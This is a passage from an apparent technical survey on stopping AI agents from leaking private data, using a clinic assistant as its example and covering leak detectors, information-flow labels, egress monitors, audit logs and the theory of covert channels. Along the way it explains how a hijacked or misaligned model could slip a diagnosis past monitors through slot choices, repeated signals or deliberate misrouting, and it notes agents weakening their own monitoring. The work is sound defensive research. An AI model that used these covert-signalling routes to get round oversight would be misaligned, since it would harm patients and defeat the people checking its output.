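PRISM, the researchers' own design, checks for leaks while the model is writing. When a model copies a key, it gives each next token a very high probability, whereas several tokens are usually plausible when it composes a sentence. PRISM combines this probability with other signs, such as a password-like format, to decide when to mask a token or stop the output. High probability alone doesn't prove a leak, because the tokens in a harmless file name can be just as predictable when the model is quoting it.

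The paper's figures for PRISM are inconsistent. Its risk score was high enough to stop 1,359 of the 2,000 outputs, yet the paper reports that 89.3% passed through unchanged. The detector also missed 28.8% of leaks, although no task leaked. Tapwal and colleagues partly attribute this to a second check on the finished text, but they report that removing that check made no difference. The rule-based filter and the language-model judge have identical results in every column, which is very unlikely for two methods so different. The reported absence of leaks is therefore weak evidence that PRISM prevents them. The study is more convincing about ordinary credential scanners, which missed many secrets at their default settings. In a separate test, light reformatting cut detect-secrets' detection rate from 98.6% to 4.1%.

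Some leaks contain no private text for a scanner to find. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who gives an agent a list of real and invented facts about someone and asks it to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the outsider learns which facts are true from the entries that remain. A scanner would pass these deletions, as it would the appointment signal.

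### Tracking labels instead of words

In information-flow control, software labels data at its source and assumes that anything the model writes after reading that data may contain it. The software therefore doesn't need to recognise a secret in its new form. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for agents. The steps for the email to the contractor are as follows.

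1. The conversation starts with a public label.
2. The assistant opens the patient's file. The tool returns the text with the label "clinic staff only".
3. The software gives the whole conversation the same label, because it can't tell which parts of the model's later output depend on the file.
4. The model asks to email a summary to the contractor. The text of the email carries the label too, even if the model has reworded or encoded the diagnosis.
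5. An ordinary program compares the label with the address before running the call. The contractor isn't on the clinic's staff, so the program refuses. It would allow the same email to the patient's cardiologist at the clinic.

The result is the same whether the model is careless, hijacked or misaligned, because the model has no part in the last step. When text draws on several sources, only people allowed to read all of them may receive it. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Cara.

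Labels can also record whether the agent has read anything untrusted, such as a stranger's email. If it has, the policy can block consequential actions, such as bank transfers, which limits what a prompt injection can achieve.

This design can stop the appointment signal. If the assistant has read the diagnosis, its choice of slot carries the "clinic staff only" label. The contractor can read the calendar, so the software refuses the booking. But it would also refuse a booking whose slot wasn't chosen to signal anything, for the same reason.

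Costa and colleagues reduce this problem with a system called Fides, which hides restricted data from the model. The model receives a placeholder instead of the diagnosis, so it can email the diagnosis to the cardiologist and choose a slot without knowing what the diagnosis is. If the task requires information from the hidden text, a second model with no tools can read the text and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so ten answers can reveal up to ten bits.

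Fides controls the data in tool calls, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something. Full noninterference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Their model does not cover timing or packet length.

### How much useful work the refusals prevent

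Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with GPT-4o as the model. The task figures in the table come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks in separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
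| Fides with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks. However, its average completion rate across the four settings was 50%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss and raised Fides's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some refusals were correct, because several banking tasks told the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which is the behaviour a prompt injection exploits.

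No attack succeeded, partly because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A clinic wouldn't have a list of the fields that attacks would use.

AgentDojo also no longer distinguishes good defences from bad ones, because its attacks are too easy to resist. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested two secure agent designs on the benchmark's 105 Slack attacks, and every model resisted all of them even with the security policies turned off. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left AgentDojo out because current frontier models resist its attacks without a defence.

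Tests of APPA used two other benchmarks and three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. APPA has a temporary copy of the agent read risky material. The copy can return only fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a severity level, so the main agent keeps its permissions. APPA also checks the label that a call would produce. Without this check, a call to a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step would pass, because the agent hadn't read anything confidential when it made the call.

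No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. On the benchmark of long office tasks, APPA completed 88% to 90%, compared with 90% to 92.5% for matched versions without enforcement. It completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks on the other benchmark. When the researchers removed the temporary copies, Luna's completion rate on the office tasks fell to 56.5%.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested their own design, and the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs. The versions of Fides they built for comparison lacked several of the rules that the office benchmark tests. Their results show that the loss can be small when someone has written accurate rules for the job, which a clinic would have to do for itself.

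Shim and colleagues tested a defence against leaks of private data rather than prompt injection. Their system, FlowSeal, tracks which private records an agent has read and checks every outgoing call. Across their tests, 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked. With FlowSeal, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

FlowSeal loses little usefulness because a separate language model can clear a message that reveals nothing from the protected records. Shim and colleagues therefore prove that private data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless that model makes a mistake. The model receives only the records and the proposed message, so an outsider can't argue with it. But the design assumes an honest agent, so the tests provide little evidence about whether it would stop an agent that words a message to get past the check.

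Labels also tend to accumulate, which is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this without language models. In a system of five agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Labels spread less with more agents, but a fully connected system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links to monitor, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so these systems still need a way to decide when to remove a label.

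*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In tests on AgentDojo, it removed significantly more unneeded labels than six of seven alternatives and kept almost all the labels that mattered for attacks. The original rule gives a stronger guarantee because it never drops a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests asking a person to authorise exceptions, which works only if requests are rare enough for the person to read them properly.

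### A monitor on every outgoing message

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue for a reference monitor, a separate program outside the model that checks its actions. A model receives trusted instructions and untrusted documents as one stream of tokens, so an attacker can imitate the instructions. The monitor can check where each piece came from and refuse forbidden actions, however persuasive the text is. It protects only the calls that go through it, and Bhattarai and Vu don't claim that it prevents harm through permitted actions, such as a misleading email from someone allowed to send email.

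*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, May 2026) applies the older research on channel capacity to this kind of monitor. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send. He tested his own design, and his company, Enclawed, builds such software.

All outgoing text passes through one point, where a series of checks can allow, rewrite, delay or cancel each message. The monitor first normalises the text by removing differences that a reader wouldn't notice but a program could use as a code, such as the order of fields in a structured record. It then searches for credentials and estimates how many bits of hidden information the remaining text could carry. If an enforcing check crashes, the monitor cancels the message.

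Each destination has a budget of suspicious bits, which refills at a fixed rate. If the budget holds at most B bits and refills at r bits per hour, the suspicious bits that can leave in t hours are at most

B + r × t.

With a budget of 64 bits and a refill of 2 bits per hour, at most 112 bits could leave in a day, and sending a 256-bit encryption key would take four days. An ordinary random-looking reference number also uses up the budget, because the monitor deliberately overestimates. But the limit covers only the bits the monitor counts, so if it counts none for the choice among four appointments, the budget never stops that signal. A sender with several allowed destinations also has several budgets.

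To measure what still gets through, Metere hides random bits in messages, passes them through the monitor, and has a receiver who knows the code try to recover them. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the bit the receiver reads, the leftover capacity is their mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum covers every combination of hidden and recovered bits. If the receiver gets 90% of the bits right, with errors equally likely in both directions, each hidden bit conveys about 0.53 bits. If the monitor has destroyed the signal, Y is independent of X and the result is zero. Metere also subtracts a small correction, because a limited sample tends to show some relationship by chance.

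With every check enforced, none of the tested text codes could get any hidden data through. In the default mode, which flags some suspicious messages but still sends them, four of the codes carried their full content. One method of hiding data in images still worked under the strictest settings, but with a limit on the number of bits per image.

These zeros apply to codes that the designer chose and built defences against, so they don't rule out a model finding another code. Metere notes that an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. More generally, monitoring may never establish that a sender that can choose its signals has sent nothing. The benchmark measures only leaks, not how often the monitor would delay or change legitimate messages. Metere's rules treat certain synonyms as interchangeable, so a clinic would need to make sure that the rules don't alter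 medical instructions.

### Logs as evidence and as a hazard

Investigators need a log to find out what an agent did and whether a monitor worked, but the log may also contain a diagnosis or password that the monitor stopped the agent from sending.

A separate service should record each event as it happens. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, switch it off or read it, because OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring and other agents repeated passwords they found in logs. Even a protected log can be incomplete. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that their log records outcomes as the tools report them. If an email goes out but the confirmation never returns, the log won't show a completed action, so investigators should also check the mail server's records.

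Tamper-evident storage reveals later changes. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is a cryptographic hash function, which makes it impractical to find a different entry with the same fingerprint. Changing the tenth entry changes the tenth fingerprint and all those after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a machine under someone else's control. The chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

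Redaction should happen before the software writes a log entry, because backups and monitoring vendors may copy it within seconds. Replacing a patient's date of birth with "[date]" is safe but prevents investigators from telling whether two entries refer to the same person. An ordinary hash of the date keeps that link, but a thief could recover the date by trying all of the about 36,500 dates in a century. A hash that also uses a secret key prevents this if the key is stored elsewhere.

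Most engineers need only the tool's name, the time and any error message. The clinic can encrypt the full text, give the key to a few investigators and log their access. If the chain of fingerprints covers the encrypted entries, the clinic can later make a patient's text unreadable by destroying that patient's key, without breaking the chain.

The false police tip showed that a log has to be kept until someone reads it. After the review, a clinic could delete the full text and keep a shorter record of each call's tool, destination, label and monitor decision. That record would help investigators trace a slow leak, although they couldn't examine the wording again.

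The law may set a minimum period for keeping logs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A clinic covered by these duties that relied on OpenAI's compliance logs would have to download them within the 30 days they are available. An assistant that only books appointments may not count as high-risk, but one that prioritises emergency patients would.

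Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. An operator should check whether a postponement has taken legal effect before relying on the later dates.

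### What the designs cover

None of the four designs monitors the packet sizes and times that an eavesdropper can measure, or the delays that reveal what is in a shared cache. Metere's monitor comes closest, because its strictest mode releases whole messages on a fixed schedule. This closed the timing channel in his test but makes users wait, and the monitor doesn't control the packets of a streamed answer.

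Trajectory review covers the most kinds of output but comes too late to stop irreversible actions, so it also needs a check before the tool call. Label checks suit data whose permitted readers the clinic can list, and an egress monitor can limit some of the leaks that missing labels allow. The table shows what each design can check if the developer connects it to the relevant output.

| Output | Trajectory review | Content scanning | Information-flow control | Egress monitor |
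|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed answer | After the user has read it | Before display, if the system holds the text | If the policy also covers replies to users | Before display, if the system holds the text |
| Reasoning trace | Yes, if the provider shares it | Only if it leaves the system | Labels cover it, but nobody reads it | Only if it leaves the system |
| Tool-call arguments | After the call | Before the call, if the secret is recognisable | Before the call, whatever the wording | Before the call, if the call passes through the monitor |
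| Message to another agent | After delivery | With a scanner between the agents | Yes, if the label travels with the message | Only if the other agent is outside the system |
| Memory entry | After the agent saves it | With a scanner before saving | Yes, if the software saves the label too | Only when the content later leaves |
| Log line | Yes, as part of the record | With a scanner before writing | If the policy treats the log as a destination | Only if the log goes to an outside vendor |
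| Key-value cache | No | No | No | No |
| Packet sizes and times | No | No | No | Only the timing of whole messages |

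## What theory says about monitoring a sender that chooses what to reveal

Metere's egress monitor stopped the text codes he had prepared for, but a capable model might choose a different one. Cryptographers faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, without learning which silos held them. Simmons (1998) explains in *The history of subliminal channels* that the messages needed digital signatures to prove the United States hadn't forged them. Those signatures could carry information that nobody could detect, and ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

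In 1983 Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through a warden, who delivers only those that look innocent. They must hide the plan inside ordinary-looking messages, a practice known as steganography. Simmons reports in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that finding out whether a hidden channel exists can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

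Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* distinguishes passive wardens, who only observe messages, from active wardens, who change them. US postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. They deleted the X's in lovers' letters, moved the hands of watches and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", suggesting that the choice of word carried a hidden message.

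A clinic that checks what its booking agent sends to an outside contractor is in the warden's position. The classical defences are to list the channels, limit their capacity, audit their use, add noise and restrict messages to a fixed format. Each relies on assumptions that may not hold for a capable model.

### Listing the channels

Lampson wanted designers to list every channel and block it, though he doubted anyone could do so rigorously. Part of that list is no harder to write for an AI agent than it was for a program in 1973. The calendar, files and network connections belong to the software around the model, and an engineer can enter them in a matrix like Kemmerer's. Removing an agent's network connection prevents leaks through it, however capable the agent is.

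The model's own choices are the difficult part to check. An engineer can, at least in principle, read a conventional program to see what signals it sends. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that a trained model generally has no complete specification to check. If an agent writes a program, someone may be able to certify that program, but not the model that wrote it. Researchers can search a model's internal activity for a hidden code, but this helps only if they can understand what they find, and deliberate obfuscation can prevent that.

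Agents that learn to work together can also settle on any of several equally good conventions, much as a country can drive on the left or the right. An outsider who can't rerun the training can't predict which convention they will adopt. A strange but consistent habit could therefore be a code or a harmless accident of training. Listing channels still helps because engineers can close some of them, but no list will include every code a model might send through the rest.

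### Limiting capacity

If a channel has to stay open, the customer can limit how much information it carries. Schroeder de Witt accepts that such limits are correct, but argues that limiting bits doesn't necessarily limit harm.

He starts from Lampson's bill. Suppose an old proprietary program calculates the bill, and the customer can't inspect the program or repeat the calculation. She can check only that the amount looks plausible. The only limit she can guarantee on the leak is the amount of information one bill can carry, multiplied by the number of bills.

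Now suppose the program and its owner can both reason. Because they share general knowledge about the world, each can work out which fact in the data would do the most damage. The bill then only has to carry the answer, because they don't need to use any capacity to agree on which fact to send. For a yes-or-no fact, one bit is enough. Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem.

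Suppose a patient's record has 2,000 characters, or about 16,000 bits, and a monitor lets at most one hidden bit per patient reach the contractor. Less than 0.01% of the record can leak. That bit might reveal whether the patient's house number is odd, which does no harm, but the same limit also allows it to reveal whether she has HIV, which could lead to her losing a job.

Rare diagnoses take even less capacity. If 1% of patients have HIV, the answer for an average patient contains

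−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Someone who already has a list of 1,000 patients would need only about 81 bits to learn which of them have the condition. The example budget for Metere's monitor would let that many bits out in a day.

Parts of this argument are old. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion already considered more than capacity, and they suggested tightening it for more sensitive messages. Quantitative information flow, a branch of security research, scores leaks by how much they help an adversary. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that work but says that in it the analyst specifies in advance what the adversary values, whereas capable agents can choose the most damaging fact themselves.

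That difference is easy to overstate, since a malicious owner in 1973 could have written a program that always sent the diagnosis. But the owner would have had to decide in advance what to look for, while a model could pick out something nobody had anticipated, such as a doctor's note about a patient's affair.

### When a limit on bits still limits harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which is enough for a capacity limit to protect the customer:

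1. The sender isn't strategic.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact.

Ordinary limits often satisfy condition 3 when the harm depends on a large amount of data. A diagnosis is much harder to protect, because a capacity slightly below the information it contains isn't low enough. If half of all patients have a condition, its presence is one bit of information, and a channel that carries half a bit per patient can still let an outsider guess correctly 89% of the time. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact.

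Condition 1 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a model can accidentally reveal a sensitive fact through its one bit, as the clicks in AgentTell showed.

### Whether the receiver would understand

A deliberate leak needs a sender with a reason to send the fact and a receiver who can interpret the signal. An attacker who has hijacked the model can supply both. A misaligned model would leak deliberately only if doing so served one of its goals. Schroeder de Witt describes strategic confinement as a general problem with capable models, but he accepts that agents' goals could keep them from harming the customer.

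Without a code agreed in advance, the sender and receiver would have to rely on what seems obvious to both. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested how well models do this. They used questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which players choose from the same list of answers and succeed if their choices match. People often manage this by picking an answer that stands out, known as a focal point or Schelling point. If mⱼ of n players choose answer j, the chance that two randomly selected players match is

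Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum covers all the answers. If seven players out of ten say "heads" and three say "tails", the chance is (42 + 6)/90, or about 53%. Even a clear preference for one answer can therefore leave coordination little better than a coin toss.

Many of the more than 20 models tested coordinated as well as people or better. When the instructions explicitly asked for coordination, the models Aharon and colleagues analysed most closely were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Models from the same family coordinated better, and prompting a mixed group to choose the most culturally relevant answer brought it up to human level.

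This makes it more plausible that a receiver would understand the signal, especially if it is closely related to the sender. Passing a secret would still be harder, because the players only had to give the same answer, whereas the contractor's agent would have to identify which fact the signal concerned and whether a morning appointment meant yes or no. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary evidence that agents' success in coordinating depends on shared material and repeated interaction, both of which a clinic can restrict.

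### Better models as monitors

Schroeder de Witt argues that although more capable models make better monitors, monitors and senders don't gain equally. Greater capability helps a monitor interpret messages, probe agents and reduce capacity, but it also helps a sender disguise its signals, confirm that it is dealing with its real partner, and save whatever capacity remains for the fact that matters most. Developers are unlikely to remove the abilities a sender uses to do this, because they want agents that can plan and predict what others will understand.

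Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, provide some evidence for the objection. Their method ignores how a message looks and measures how much it helps the receiver, compared with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Let I_rec be the receiver's improvement at some task after seeing the message, and I_sen the trusted model's improvement. The hidden share of the message's value is

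1 − I_sen / I_rec.

Suppose the contractor's agent guesses a diagnosis correctly 50% of the time without the calendar and 90% of the time with it, while the trusted model improves only from 50% to 55%. The hidden share is 1 − 5/40 = 0.875, which is a strong sign that the calendar contains a code.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to use code words when reasoning about coin flips. The hidden share was 0.92 when the trusted model knew none of the code words and 0.29 when it knew half of them. In a related test, when they made the trusted model reason for longer, it worked out the code more often and the hidden share fell.

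More capable monitors didn't always do better. When a specially trained GPT-4.1 encoded the text, monitors based on GPT-5 recovered less of it than monitors based on GPT-4.1. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that stricter safeguards limited the newer models.

The method also requires an auditor who can intercept and replay a message, test the responses without real consequences, and see an effect during the test. A clinic couldn't easily do this with someone else's agent, and it would also have to test for the right secret. A message can also leak information when its hidden share is zero. In one experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The summaries revealed nationality, but the trusted model could infer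 it at least as well as the receiver could, so nothing counted as hidden.

Schroeder de Witt's reply is convincing for monitors that interpret messages. It is weaker when a defender can redesign the system, because a model can't choose to reveal a fact it never received. He also recommends designing systems so that an undetected leak can't cause unacceptable harm. A clinic may be able to do this for passwords by replacing them every day, but it can't replace a patient's diagnosis.

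### Auditing messages

An audit works if leaking changes something the auditor can see, but Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that it may not. They consider a passive monitor that reads every message an agent sends. The monitor is given the distribution of the private data and exactly how often each message should occur, but it has no trusted record of the private data behind each message.

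The same difficulty arises with any two columns of data. Suppose a school reports that 50 of its 100 pupils study French and that 50 cycle to school. Both rows of this table fit the report.

| | French, cycles | French, doesn't cycle | No French, cycles | No French, doesn't cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Fully linked | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If you know that a pupil cycles, you learn nothing about whether she studies French in the first case, but you know for certain in the second. A more careful count wouldn't help, because the totals are already exact.

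The same logic applies if one column holds private facts and the other holds messages. Let G be the most information that any pairing with the same totals could carry. The true leak can be anything from 0 to G. In the school example, G is 1 bit. If a private fact is true half the time and the agent sends one message two-thirds of the time and another one-third, G is 0.459 bits. The totals determine the leak only if one column never varies, as when the agent always sends the same message.

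If the receiver responds to each message in a fixed way, watching what it does gives a monitor no extra information. Good performance doesn't rule out a leak either. Pandey and colleagues prove that two agents can do the same task perfectly and produce records with identical statistics, even though one reveals nothing about a private yes-or-no fact and the other reveals it completely. An experiment with a small language model supported the general result.

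The proof covers every possible sender, so it doesn't show that any given model would try to leak or could imitate an honest one perfectly. It also starts from a single message. Across several messages, a monitor can look for patterns, such as two choices that always agree when they should be independent.

An auditor needs pairs of private records and messages to measure the leak. Ten pupils in a row would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all fitting the linked pattern under the unrelated arrangement. A clinic can collect such pairs because its own software can log which record the agent read before making each booking. But someone then has to compare the private records with the messages, which is itself a privacy risk. Even with complete pairs, an auditor can miss a signal that only a receiver with a secret key can read.

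Auditors can also test agents by planting fake secrets, known as honeytokens, or by posing as an accomplice. Schroeder de Witt expects impersonation to fail once agents can authenticate their messages to each other. Such tests remain useful for careless models and for hijacked ones that follow anyone's instructions.

### Adding noise

An active warden can damage a signal without finding it. According to Anderson, the warden can block the channel completely by replacing the hidden part of the messages with noise, if he understands the messages at least as well as the prisoners do and can cleanly separate the hidden part from the visible content.

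The clinic's calendar can meet both requirements. If four slots suit a patient equally well, ordinary software can pick one at random, so the agent can't signal through the choice. The software must also determine which slots are suitable, because otherwise the agent could signal through the list it proposes.

In prose, it is harder to separate what the reader needs from choices that could hide a message. A monitor can replace synonyms and standardise the layout of a medical referral, but it can't safely change which symptom comes first without knowing whether the order matters to the doctor. Schroeder de Witt cites an argument that rewording doesn't remove codes based on meaning, and a finding that simple rewording makes agents considerably less useful. However, none of the hiding schemes he reviews has a general guarantee of surviving an active monitor.

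If the warden can't separate the two parts, noise only slows the channel, because the sender can still get a bit through by repeating it. Suppose noise flips a signal 40% of the time, so each message carries only about 0.03 bits. If the sender repeats a bit in 101 messages, a receiver who takes the majority value will be right about 98% of the time.

Rewording can also expose a code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to rewrite encoded reasoning so that a trusted model could use it too, which nearly eliminated the hidden share. This would help an overseer learn what a model is hiding, but it wouldn't help a clinic protect a diagnosis, because the information still reaches the receiver.

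### Fixing the form of messages

The strongest guarantee comes from leaving the sender very little choice. Lampson's rule of masking let the customer determine everything that went into the bill. Pandey and colleagues tested a similar restriction on an agent that reads incident reports and routes each to one of 16 destinations, one for each combination of four fault types and four severity levels.

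1. The agent writes its message as usual.
2. A trusted program finds the destination in the message, using the same rules as the receiver.
3. The program discards the text and sends a fixed phrase for that destination, or a standard rejection if it can't find a valid one.
4. The receiver acts on the phrase.

The receiver used only the destination, so it makes the same decision as it would have from the original message, even when the agent is wrong. The agent's wording, punctuation and extra details never leave the system. The timing of the message would need a separate control.

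A message chosen from 17 possible phrases can carry at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits. Most of this information is the destination, which the receiver is supposed to learn. When the agent picks the correct destination, the phrase depends only on the incident and reveals nothing more about the rest of the record, so any further leak has to come from mistakes.

Let ε be the share of messages with the wrong destination. Let B be a private yes-or-no fact that is balanced, meaning that it is equally likely to be true or false among the incidents that belong at each destination. Pandey and colleagues prove that the phrase reveals at most 2ε bits about B to someone who already knows the correct destination. In their test, the agent misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents, which gives

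2 × 115/8,192 ≈ 0.028 bits.

Someone guessing B would be right at most 51.4% of the time, instead of 50%. Allowing for sampling error in the misrouting rate raises the limit to 0.033 bits.

The limit holds for every sender, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver. To apply it, the clinic doesn't need to know the code, the model's motives or what honest messages look like. A sender can raise the limit only by making more mistakes, which an auditor can count. For a balanced fact, the limit comes close to Schroeder de Witt's requirement that the channel carry almost no information about the fact.

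Rare facts can still leak. Without the assumption of balance, the proven limit at the same error rate is 0.163 bits. A diagnosis shared by 1% of patients contains only 0.08 bits, so the limit doesn't rule out revealing it completely. An agent could reveal the diagnosis by misrouting exactly those patients, and its error rate would be 1%, lower than the rate in the test. To prevent this, the clinic would need far fewer errors or a check on whether errors affect some groups of patients more than others. Small leaks can also add up if the same patient appears in many messages.

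Lampson's masking would eliminate the errors too, because it leaves the service nothing to decide. A clinic could do the same if a simple rule determined where each referral goes, but it uses a model because referrals are too varied for that. The clinic can therefore limit which messages the model can send, but it has to let the model choose among them.

Limiting the sender to fixed phrases makes it less flexible. It could use sixteen phrases to cover four departments at four levels of urgency, but not to tell a cardiologist that a patient is deaf and needs a letter instead of a phone call. Adding a field with 1,000 permitted values would cover more cases, but the field could also carry up to ten more bits. The guarantee doesn't apply when the receiver needs free text, so it excludes many of the emails and summaries people want language models to write. A clinic could use fixed phrases for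 routine referrals and have staff read the exceptions. They would probably notice a diagnosis in plain words but could easily miss a coded one.
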